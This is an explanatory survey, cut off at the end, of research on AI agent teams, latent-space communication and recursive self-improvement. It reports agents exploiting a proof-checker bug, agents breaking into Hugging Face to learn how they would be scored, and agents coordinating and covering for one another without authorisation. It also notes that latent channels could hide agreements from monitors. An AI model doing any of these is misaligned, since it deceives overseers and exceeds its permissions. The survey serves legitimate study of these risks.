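*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes Interlat, a method in which the sending agent collects the numbers from its last layer for each token of a message. A small trained adapter rescales them, and the receiving agent takes them as input in place of words. Agents that run the same model don't need an adapter. In LatentMAS, the receiver takes over the sender's whole KV cache and continues as if it had done the work itself. *KVMARK* (2026) reports that this works consistently better than text on mathematics, common-sense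 and programming tests.

A receiver's results can improve even if it doesn't use the message. In *Draft-KV*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested for this by sending the receiver a message about a different question. They tried this with LatentMAS and with Cache-to-Cache, which trains a translator between two models' caches. On one set of science questions, Cache-to-Cache raised the receiver's accuracy by 15.44 percentage points, and 15.02 of those points remained when the message was about the wrong question. Across five comparisons of this kind, the right message never added more than 0.60 points over the wrong one. With Cache-to-Cache, most of the gain apparently came from training the translator. Replacing the sender with one whose own accuracy was 30 points higher improved the pair by only 3.5 points.

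Wu and colleagues then built a channel that does carry content. The sender drafts an answer, and the receiver gets the part of the sender's cache built up while drafting. A model with half a billion weights scored 37% on a general-knowledge test by itself, 78% with messages from a model with 8 billion weights, and 36% with messages about the wrong questions. Sending the cache worked better than sending the same draft as text in 33 of 35 comparisons, with an average advantage of about six points. Part of that advantage may be because such a small receiver reads text badly.

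*Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) shows how fragile the exchange can be. One copy of a small model read a passage containing a fact, and another copy read the same passage with the fact blanked out. The second copy answered 18% of the questions without help and 66.5% when it could read the full passage. The researchers then gave it the correct cache but swapped part of each entry for the closest match that the same model had produced on other texts. Accuracy fell to zero, although the substitutes were very similar to the originals. The second copy did much better when it kept its own cache and could also consult the first copy's. After a little training, it did as well as if it had read the full passage.

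Deng and colleagues tried to share states between different families of models, but every attempt failed. The *Draft-KV* channel did work between families, but it needed separate training for each pair of models. Deng and colleagues also cite a controlled study by Wenzel in which direct exchange performed as well as text but never better, and they report that agents in deployed teams still communicate in text.

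Speed is a more dependable benefit, since the sender doesn't have to write its message one token at a time. In early experiments in *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026), models with different contexts communicated 8.5 times faster than through text and gave more accurate answers. Direct exchange seems to help most when the sender has read something that the receiver hasn't. In that situation, the method in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and models. But all these experiments used fairly small models and mostly short questions, so they are weak evidence about leading models on long projects.

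### Messages that people cannot read

A manager can read what two agents write to each other, but not the numbers in their caches. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes this as a trade-off for the extra bandwidth, because a shared language also lets bystanders follow a conversation. Safety researchers have asked developers to keep models reasoning in words for the same reason. If two agents agree in English to skip a safety test, a person or a monitoring program can notice. If they agree through their internal states, a monitor would first have to translate those states, and the translation might be wrong.

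*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that the internal states agents exchange as messages may contain sensitive information, even though people cannot read them. The channels in the paper also needed training for each task, and reusing one on a different task brought no detectable benefit. English has a large practical advantage here because every model already handles it.

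### Does a narrow channel help people think?

Neil Lawrence argues that people benefit from their narrow bandwidth. His argument rests on a ratio he calls the embodiment factor, which is how much a mind can process divided by how much it can take in or send out. The ratio is very high for people and much lower for computers. For example, a buyer who has watched a supplier miss forty deliveries can't describe every one in full to a colleague, so the buyer says the supplier is unreliable. This requires the idea of reliability, which will also help the buyer judge the next supplier. A machine could send all forty delivery records without ever forming that idea.

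Some evidence supports the link between limits on information processing and the structure of language. In *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, Futrell and Hahn (2025) simulated codes that keep predictive information low. Predictive information measures how much a listener can infer about the later part of a message from the earlier part, and so roughly how much the listener has to keep in mind. The resulting codes had parts resembling words and phrases, and real languages also scored low on the measure. This helps explain why languages have words, but it doesn't show that someone with more bandwidth would think less deeply.

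Models learn human abstractions from their training text, and they also have bottlenecks of their own, which weakens Lawrence's argument. Training has to compress the useful content of tens of trillions of tokens into perhaps a trillion weights, which would be impossible without finding general patterns. Developers can also limit the length of messages between agents when that helps, whereas people can't increase their bandwidth when they need to send more.

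### Identical agents in one team

Faster messages are only useful if agents can divide the work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins et al., 2026) tested whether Amdahl's law, which limits how much a project can gain when only part of it speeds up, also applies to teams of agents. Each team had one to five copies of a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). The teams wrote a mathematics library, analysed data or drew an image with code. Each job had 20 subtasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on earlier ones.

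If 90% of the work can run in parallel, Amdahl's law allows five agents to finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one. If only 20% can, the limit is 1.2 times. In the results, the gains shrank as less of the work could run in parallel, from large on the most parallel jobs to almost none on the most sequential. Even on the parallel jobs, teams overall stayed clearly below the limit, although teams of Claude agents came close to it.

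These teams had their subtasks assigned in advance. When agents chose their own, the median team was slower than a single agent, with a speedup of 0.88 compared with 1.36 for teams with assigned work. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' finished work, and started subtasks before the parts they depended on existed. They also sent more messages and had more rounds in which they talked without completing anything. The one advantage of letting agents choose their own work was that fast agents could take over from slow ones.

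Teams also use more tokens than a single agent. On the most sequential jobs, teams with assigned work used 5.8 times as many and finished only 1.13 times as fast. Agents used some of the tokens to encourage each other.

Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, explain why a team can be slower than one agent even when the subtasks look independent. A single agent needs the sum of the times for all the subtasks. A team needs

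time = longest subtask + re-exploration + alignment

Re-exploration is the time workers spend rediscovering what the planning agent already knew. Alignment is the time spent making their outputs fit together. Suppose a manual has four chapters that take ten minutes each. One agent finishes in 40 minutes. Four agents could finish in ten, but if they spend 15 minutes rediscovering the plan and 20 reconciling their terms and layout, they take 45.

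Copying offers a remedy that human teams don't have. In SquidAgent, each worker starts as a copy of the planning agent with its whole conversation in context, so it has little to rediscover. The planner also writes down shared conventions before the workers start. If writing them takes five minutes, the manual is ready in 15. On nine tasks, SquidAgent finished 2.6 times as fast on average as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It split work among several agents only when the formula predicted that doing so would save time.

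### How large should a team be?

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 agents working alone, in ten teams of ten, and in one team of 100. Every agent worked for 12 hours on each of 12 problems, and a program picked the best result. The problems included proving theorems, speeding up code for graphics chips and designing a beam. Teams had no manager or roles, only a forum where agents could post notes.

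Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 problems and scored 27% higher on average. On one long mathematical proof, the teams scored 54.8 out of 100, while the independent agents scored 19.0. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four problems where the researchers tested that setup.

A simple formula explains most of this. If results follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N results is on average

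best = μ + σ × a(N)

The best of N results should exceed the average by a(N) standard deviations, where a(N) is 1.54 for ten results and 2.51 for 100. On a machine-learning problem, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. The teams' higher average outweighs having a tenth as many attempts, because a(N) grows slowly. A single team of 100 would get only one attempt, so it would need to average about 92 to do as well.

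Teams averaged more because their members copied what worked. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. In a large team, copying draws everyone towards one solution, and they stop exploring others. However, Wang and colleagues ran each of the largest teams only a few times. In teams of 64 or more, the forum's index also listed only new and unread posts, so a better forum might have helped them.

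Adding a second agent to exchange ideas with also helped more than giving one agent more time. On the machine-learning problem, extending an agent's session from six hours to 12 raised its average score by 0.7 points, while a team of two working for six hours scored 5.4 points more.

Putting an agent in charge made the teams worse. On a problem about groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while teams without a manager averaged 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's results only through it. Assigned work was faster when agents had 20 known subtasks, but Wang's agents were searching for a solution that nobody could plan in advance. The result weakens the case for an AI manager that hears from everyone, since its fast reading doesn't help workers who could have talked to each other directly.

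Software engineers have long known that large teams can be slow. Frederick Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late project makes it later. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for the same effect by having one to 32 agents build eight web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight.

This is weaker evidence for an ideal team size than it sounds, because total token use rose with every increase in team size. If one agent uses 8,000 tokens and eight agents use 40,000 between them, use per agent falls to 5,000 but total use rises fivefold. The researchers also did not compare the quality of the software that different-sized teams produced. The best size depends on the job too, since eight agents could each do one of eight independent translations without communicating.

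### A formula for agents and time

Researchers led by Meta have fitted a formula for how results improve with more agents and more time. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, entered a team of agents in 30 past machine-learning competitions and calculated what percentage of the human entrants it would have beaten. Each agent had its own chip and improved on programs from a shared collection. The formula for the average percentile P, with N agents and t hours, is

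P = 100 × g/(g + 1)

g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

With logarithms to base 10, it gives the values below, with the measured percentiles in brackets.

| Agents | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5 (41.3) | 57.4 (56.8) | 63.0 (63.5) |
| 4 | 54.7 (56.9) | 69.7 (71.2) | 74.4 (76.5) |
| 8 | 59.6 (59.9) | 73.8 (71.8) | 78.0 (76.0) |

Eight agents working for three hours did about three points better than one agent working for 24 hours, which uses the same amount of chip time. The long-term gain depended on sharing. Eight agents without the shared collection soon levelled off at about the same percentile as a single agent with plenty of time.

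The formula fits the data closely overall, but it may miss a limit on the gains from adding agents. It predicts that going from four agents to eight adds about four points after a day. The measured gain was 0.6 points, and after three days eight agents scored slightly lower than four. The measurements are uncertain by more than three points either way, so the gains may have stopped at four agents or may have continued. The formula can't show which, because Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a form that always rises towards 100.

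Taken at face value, the formula predicts that 1,000 agents would reach an average percentile of 87 after a day, 13 points higher than eight agents, using 125 times as many chips. Switching from Gemini 3.0 to Gemini 3.1 was a more efficient way to improve. Eight agents running the newer model reached 81.5 after a day, which the formula predicts would take about 66 agents running the older one.

### Many attempts at one problem

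Independent attempts can make a rare success almost certain. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A company that can run a thousand copies could therefore solve problems that a single copy almost always gets wrong. This works very well for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, since a wrong proof does no harm and one right proof is enough.

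For most other work, someone has to recognise the right answer. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 attempts, it accepts about ten correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so five out of six accepted answers are wrong. Making more attempts doesn't improve that ratio, but using a better checker does.

In the Meta experiment, lucky results and faulty tests misled agents when they tested their own programs. One kind of bug gave perfect marks to any program, which ruined the rest of the search. Scoring every program with the same hidden test raised the average percentile by 13 points after 24 hours and 18 points after 72. Without the hidden test, two more days of work brought no improvement.

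The formula also assumes that p is above zero. If every copy lacks an idea that the problem requires, a thousand attempts will all fail. Using an average p across different problems is also misleading. If copies always solve half the problems and never solve the other half, they will solve 50% of the problems whether they make one attempt at each or a thousand.

### Why a thousand copies may count as ten

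When nobody can check an answer, a company might ask many copies of an AI model and take the average or the majority view. This works well if the copies' errors are independent, because high and low guesses cancel out. But copies of one model tend to make the same errors, since they have the same weights. If their training data contained an outdated figure for the cost of a bridge, they will all guess too low.

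The size of the problem depends on the correlation ρ between any two copies' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. When each estimate has an error variance of σ², the average of n estimates has a variance of σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ)/n. With fully independent estimates it would be σ²/n. The n copies are therefore worth

effective number = n/(1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent opinions.

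| Copies | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between their errors is 0.1, a thousand copies count as about ten independent advisers. The million copies that a leading company might run would count as only slightly more, because the effective number can never exceed one divided by the correlation. Human experts who read the same textbooks also make correlated errors, but they at least have different teachers and careers.

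Using different models helps more than adding copies of the same one. A thousand copies of one model, with a correlation of 0.1 among them, would be worth about ten independent opinions. If ten unrelated models each supplied 100 copies, with the same correlation among copies of each model and none between models, the thousand copies would be worth about 92. Real models train on much of the same text, so the gain would be smaller.

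Discussion can make agents' errors more alike. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues in which communicating agents reached a consensus that looked like stronger evidence than it was. If 95 of 100 agents agree after reading each other's answers, they may only be repeating the first one. A company that wants independent opinions should collect them before the agents talk.

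These limits apply when many copies answer the same question. A thousand copies preparing a thousand different tax returns do a thousand times the work of one, even if their mistakes are correlated, though a shared mistake would appear in every return.

### Do copies cooperate perfectly?

Writers on superintelligence often expect copies of an AI system to cooperate unusually well because they share goals. Sotala listed shared goals among the advantages of digital minds, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that groups of AI systems could be highly coordinated, with copies of a single agent as the extreme case. This view has some merit, because human organisations put a lot of effort into contracts, bonuses and audits to manage employees who have their own interests. An employee might hide a useful result from a rival for promotion, but a copy has no career to protect and no reason to hide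 results unless its training or instructions give it one.

But shared aims don't prevent misunderstandings. The agents that overwrote each other's files were identical and had the same goal of making the program work. They failed because each had only its own context, which didn't show what the others were doing. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* reports that Cemri and colleagues examined more than 1,600 records of agent teams and found that agents working at cross purposes were one of the three main types of failure, and that teams often did hardly better than a single agent.

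Copies of a model may not share the same aims, because a model's aims depend partly on the instructions in its context, which can differ from copy to copy. If a buyer and a seller both use the same model to negotiate, each copy should try to get a good price for its own client, and the two are equally skilled opponents because they have identical weights.

Copies can also agree too readily. In Wang's teams, agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. This spreads good solutions quickly, but if no agent objects, a bad solution will spread just as fast. A company could instruct some copies to look for faults, which is easier than persuading employees to criticise their boss. However, a copy is likely to miss faults that its training did not prepare it to notice.

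Even when copies cooperate well, the people in charge may not benefit. In August 2026, METR documented many agents coordinating in ways nobody had authorised. Agents that share an aim their developer did not intend can divide the work, pass on what they find and cover for one another, just as they would on an assigned task.

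## Can an AI system improve itself, and what would hold it back?

More speed, more copies and better teamwork all get more work out of a model, but they don't improve the skill it gained in training. Self-improvement would. AI systems would do the research that leads to better AI systems, which would then do the next round of research. AI already does part of this work. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder as AI improves, and the published estimates are too uncertain to settle the question.

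### Three routes to better AI

A developer can copy an AI system, alter one part of the copy and keep whichever of the two performs better, which a hospital can't do with a surgeon. If the tests are short, the developer can repeat this thousands of times a day. When AI systems do this work themselves, researchers call it recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe three routes it could take and compare each with a way people became more capable.

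One route to self-improvement is better code and designs, which has been compared to genetic evolution. Human genes change over many generations, whereas a program can change in seconds, so this route could matter much more for AI than it has for people. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs each new version and builds on the ones that score best. It made one operation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, so this is a fairly literal, though small, case of self-improvement.

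AI can also produce better training data, much as people write textbooks for the next generation. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way without any human games. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program looked ahead from those moves and usually found better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices, so the next search started from better suggestions. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a leading chess program, after about four hours of training, with no change to its code.

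Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models get worse if developers repeatedly train them on their own unchecked output. AI-generated data is therefore most useful where something can filter it, such as a proof checker or a large amount of extra computation spent on improving each answer. In chess, the rules provide a check by determining who won, but most writing has no equivalent rules.

Division of labour is the last of the three routes and the least developed. The DeepMind team points out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food. Google's AI co-scientist divides research among agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in tournaments, and it has suggested new uses for existing drugs. However, these agents are the same general model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues say the specialisation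 in today's AI groups is often superficial and think most of the gains come from working in parallel. This route would become recursive only if specialisation saved resources that the group could use for more agents and further specialisation.

### When progress speeds up

Suppose AI systems take over all research into making AI more efficient, using a fixed number of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research in a month. But each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Economists compare these two effects with a number, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Total effort means all the research done so far, including research by people.

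If r is 2, efficiency doubles whenever total effort grows by a factor of about 1.41. Starting from 100 units of past effort, the first doubling needs 41 more units. If this takes 12 months, the second doubling takes 8.5 months, because it needs 59 units but the AI systems now work twice as fast. The third needs 83 units at four times the original speed, which takes six months.

If r is 0.5, total effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double. Suppose again that the first doubling, which needs 300 units of effort, takes 12 months. The second needs 1,200 units at twice the speed, so it takes 24 months. The third needs 4,800 units at four times the speed, so it takes 48 months.

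In general,

time for each doubling = time for the previous doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, the multiplier is below 1, so progress speeds up. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The first year is the same for every case in the table.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 1,023 years |
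| 0.8 | 12 months | 14 months | 17 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 11 months | 10 months | 6 years |
| 1.4 | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months | 5 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3 years |

With r at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, much as in the speed explosion Chalmers described. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow growth long before the formula reaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows where AI research would start to level off.

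AI would continue to improve even if r were 0.5 and the loop faded, because companies are also adding computing power by buying more chips.

### What the estimates of r are worth

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r from the history of several kinds of software. They got about 1.4 for computer vision, where programs learn to recognise images, and about 0.8 for Stockfish. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden adjusted such figures for modern AI and reached a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the one before, and at 3.6 it would take about 40% less time.

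So the central estimate is just above the threshold, and the range covers almost every possible outcome. The data are poor because nobody kept a full count of the people working on computer vision, and researchers have to estimate effort from indirect signs such as published papers. Computing power also grew enormously over the same years. If better chips caused some of the improvement in software, r for research alone is lower than the history suggests.

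An estimate based on human researchers might not apply to AI systems either. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so doubling the copies may add less than doubling a group of people would. Even if r is 1.4 today, it has to fall eventually, because no algorithm can become infinitely efficient.

### How much AI research AI already does

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published measurements of how far AI has taken over their research. OpenAI's latest is *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to a September report. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks estimated at four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

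According to the September report, OpenAI measured success up to July with an AI classifier that read the records of agents' sessions and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't establish. If the November figures rest on the same method, they could be too high, since tasks with unclear outcomes are probably harder for agents. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and the mix may have changed between March and October. If they gave agents harder work as the models improved, the real progress was greater than the figures show.

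Success varies a lot with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. In the September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation, but people still decided what to work on.

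Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might overrate work by other copies of themselves, and the percentage depends on what counts as leading. Still, biased ratings alone can't easily explain such a large rise in six months unless the bias also grew.

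Neither company's percentage measures how much faster research goes. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because AI also helps people with the work they lead, or smaller if people have to spend time checking Claude's work.

For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR took a more direct approach and randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours to make a script that fine-tunes a model run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This pilot compared two models on one task with a clear score, so it does not show how much faster AI makes research as a whole.

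METR also examined Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the METR team studied internal data on released and unreleased models, staffing and compute, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

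Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. According to Globaia, METR attributed the speedup mainly to AI assisting researchers, because AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. The r calculation assumes that AI does all the research, so it describes a later stage than the one Anthropic has reached.

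### Ideas get harder to find

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in other fields. If AI research follows the same pattern, each new improvement will take more work than the last.

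Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers are much easier to add than human ones. A company could run 18 times as many within hours by taking chips from other work. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the company could reach that number in a little over a year without diverting any chips. Part of that growth comes from extra spending, however. They also estimate that running costs fall fourfold a year, and at that rate the same budget would pay for 18 times as many researchers after about two years.

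That is quicker than training 18 times as many engineers, but a larger workforce also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. If AI made research ten times faster, the work would get as much harder in four years as it otherwise would in forty, and the company would need another large increase in its workforce.

Bloom's figure is nevertheless weaker evidence for a fading loop than it appears. The 18-fold increase in research effort is about 4.2 doublings, and over roughly the same period, from 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. If total effort grew about as fast as yearly effort, each doubling of effort produced about five doublings in transistor count, so r for Moore's law was around 5 even though research got much harder. Chips weren't doing the research, so their progress didn't explode. Harder research prevents acceleration only if the difficulty rises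 faster than the researchers' ability, which is what an r below 1 means.

### Experiments need chips and time

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and one in ten leads to an improvement. If it replaces its staff with a million copies of an AI that does research, it will have far more ideas but can still run only 100 experiments a month. If the copies choose experiments well enough that three in ten succeed, progress will triple. Even if every experiment succeeded, progress would be only ten times as fast, unless the improvements also got larger.

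A more efficient training method reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. This helps if results from small experiments predict what will happen in large models, but much less if the important discoveries appear only at full scale. Leading models keep growing, so full-scale experiments keep needing more compute.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to test how well researchers can substitute for compute. In their basic model, extra researchers could make up for a lack of compute. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading models, researchers and compute were complements, so adding only researchers would soon stop helping. Data from four companies over ten years are not enough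 to show which version is right.

OpenAI says compute is one of the factors limiting its research and expects it to matter more as other obstacles shrink. METR found no obstacle that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns. These observations are of a company whose compute is still growing quickly, so they don't show what would happen if the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same.

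Some experiments also have to run in real time. An AI system that thinks 100 times faster than a person can analyse a drug trial in minutes, but the trial must still follow patients for five years to find out whether the drug prevents a second heart attack. Genewein and colleagues give weather, living organisms, economies and societies as examples of systems that may be too complex to simulate precisely enough. If models can form new concepts only by testing them against the physical world, such delays would slow AI research too.

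Self-improvement through software depends less on these slow experiments than medicine does. Many tests of a new algorithm take hours or days, and a company can run many of them at once. But a full training run takes longer, and if every generation of models needs 100 days of training, there can be at most three or four generations a year, however fast the AI researchers think. The researchers could shorten the runs or improve a model without retraining it from scratch, so this limit may rise.

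People create delays too. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company could have AI review the code instead, which would be faster but would require trusting the AI's reviews.

### Testing superhuman work

AlphaEvolve can improve a program because it can measure how fast each version runs. There is no such measurement for general intelligence, and people can't reliably judge work beyond their own ability. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. Without good tests, an AI system can't distinguish a real improvement from a change that only raises its score.

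Strong systems are also good at finding faults in tests. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which Paglieri and colleagues had a group of agents prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the agents got stuck, one found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick soon spread to other agents and other unsolved problems. If the developers had trained a new model on those "proofs", it would have learned to exploit the bug.

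AI agents can cheat on a test by attacking systems outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score them. A research process that rewards millions of agents for high scores gives them many chances to find such shortcuts.

AI can help with the testing. Some of the agents at the simulated conference exposed the cheating, tried to warn the organisers and finally staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think these agents could have contained the problem if they had been able to punish cheats or call in a human. Developers can also have AI systems write new tests, or compete against each other in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. None of these methods yet gives a general measure of superhuman ability.

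Another approach is to judge systems by the scientific progress they make, which is harder to fake. But it may take years to confirm that a theory is useful, and by then the system that proposed it could be several generations out of date. The evaluation problem therefore probably slows self-improvement least in mathematics and programming, where computers can check much of the work, and most in fields such as management and politics.

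### Physics, logic and complexity

Physical laws prevent computing performance from doubling forever, but they leave room for many more doublings. Light travels only 15 centimetres during one cycle of a 2 GHz chip, which limits how quickly distant parts of a machine can work together. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing a bit of information, but current chips use far more than this minimum. An H100 chip uses about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation, enough in theory to erase around 250 million bits at room temperature.

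Logic can also limit self-improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the new version will do better. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so such a machine would have to pass up some real improvements. Developers avoid this restriction by testing changes instead of proving they will help, but they may then accept a change that does harm in a situation they didn't test.

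Complexity theory studies how much computation different problems need. A salesman visiting 70 cities can choose among roughly 10^98 round trips, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could check them all. Yet researchers have found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points with methods that rule out most routes without checking each one. Genewein and colleagues similarly point out that a superintelligence could not search every possible chess game, but wouldn't need to in order to beat everyone.

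Theoretical limits often apply only to the hardest cases or to perfect answers, while a good approximation may take little computation. Many also rest on unproved assumptions, such as the exponential time hypothesis, for which Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations by AI systems. These limits show that a superintelligence could not do everything, but they rarely show whether it could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing.

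### Deliberate slowdown

Companies or governments could also choose to hold back self-improvement. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because early tests suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% during the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed.

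A company can therefore slow work on one dangerous model without slowing its research as a whole. Genewein and colleagues think that accidents and public opposition could lead to wider restrictions, but that economic and military competition might override them.

### Thorstad's criticism

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion. An explosion would require intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, and Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs strong evidence. He argues that growth is likely to slow down because research gets harder, bottlenecks arise and there are physical limits. He finds the main arguments for an explosion, from David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, too weak to outweigh these reasons for doubt. Chalmers, for example, assumes that a more intelligent system is proportionately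 better at designing intelligent systems, which is much of what he would need to show.

Thorstad also doubts that exponential growth in computing power brings exponential growth in intelligence. In chess, each doubling of compute has added a roughly constant number of rating points, so ratings have risen linearly while compute has grown exponentially. If research ability behaves the same way, the efficiency growth in the r calculation could be real and still make the AI researchers only slightly cleverer.

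This argument depends on the unit of measurement. On the chess rating scale, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say whether it grows linearly or exponentially. The r calculation avoids the problem by measuring research effort. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is cleverer. The extra copies help only if they find something useful to do.

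Even a short explosion would matter. If the first doubling took a year and r stayed at 1.4 for ten doublings before collapsing, AI would still become about a thousand times more efficient in five years. Thorstad's case against endless growth is strong, but it is much weaker against a short burst like this. The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic makes the start of such a burst more plausible, but it is too recent to show how many doublings would follow.

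## Would many fast copies of a human-level system amount to superintelligence?

If AI systems stopped improving once they matched human experts, companies could still run more copies of them on faster chips. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would not amount to superintelligence, even if no single system had become more intelligent. A research institute can likewise solve problems that span too many fields for any one person. However, Genewein and colleagues doubt whether companies can keep adding compute for long enough.

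A simple calculation supports the view that many fast copies of a human-level system would amount to superintelligence, and it requires surprisingly few copies. But the calculation treats all hours of work as interchangeable, which isn't true of much of the hardest work.

### The expert-hours calculation

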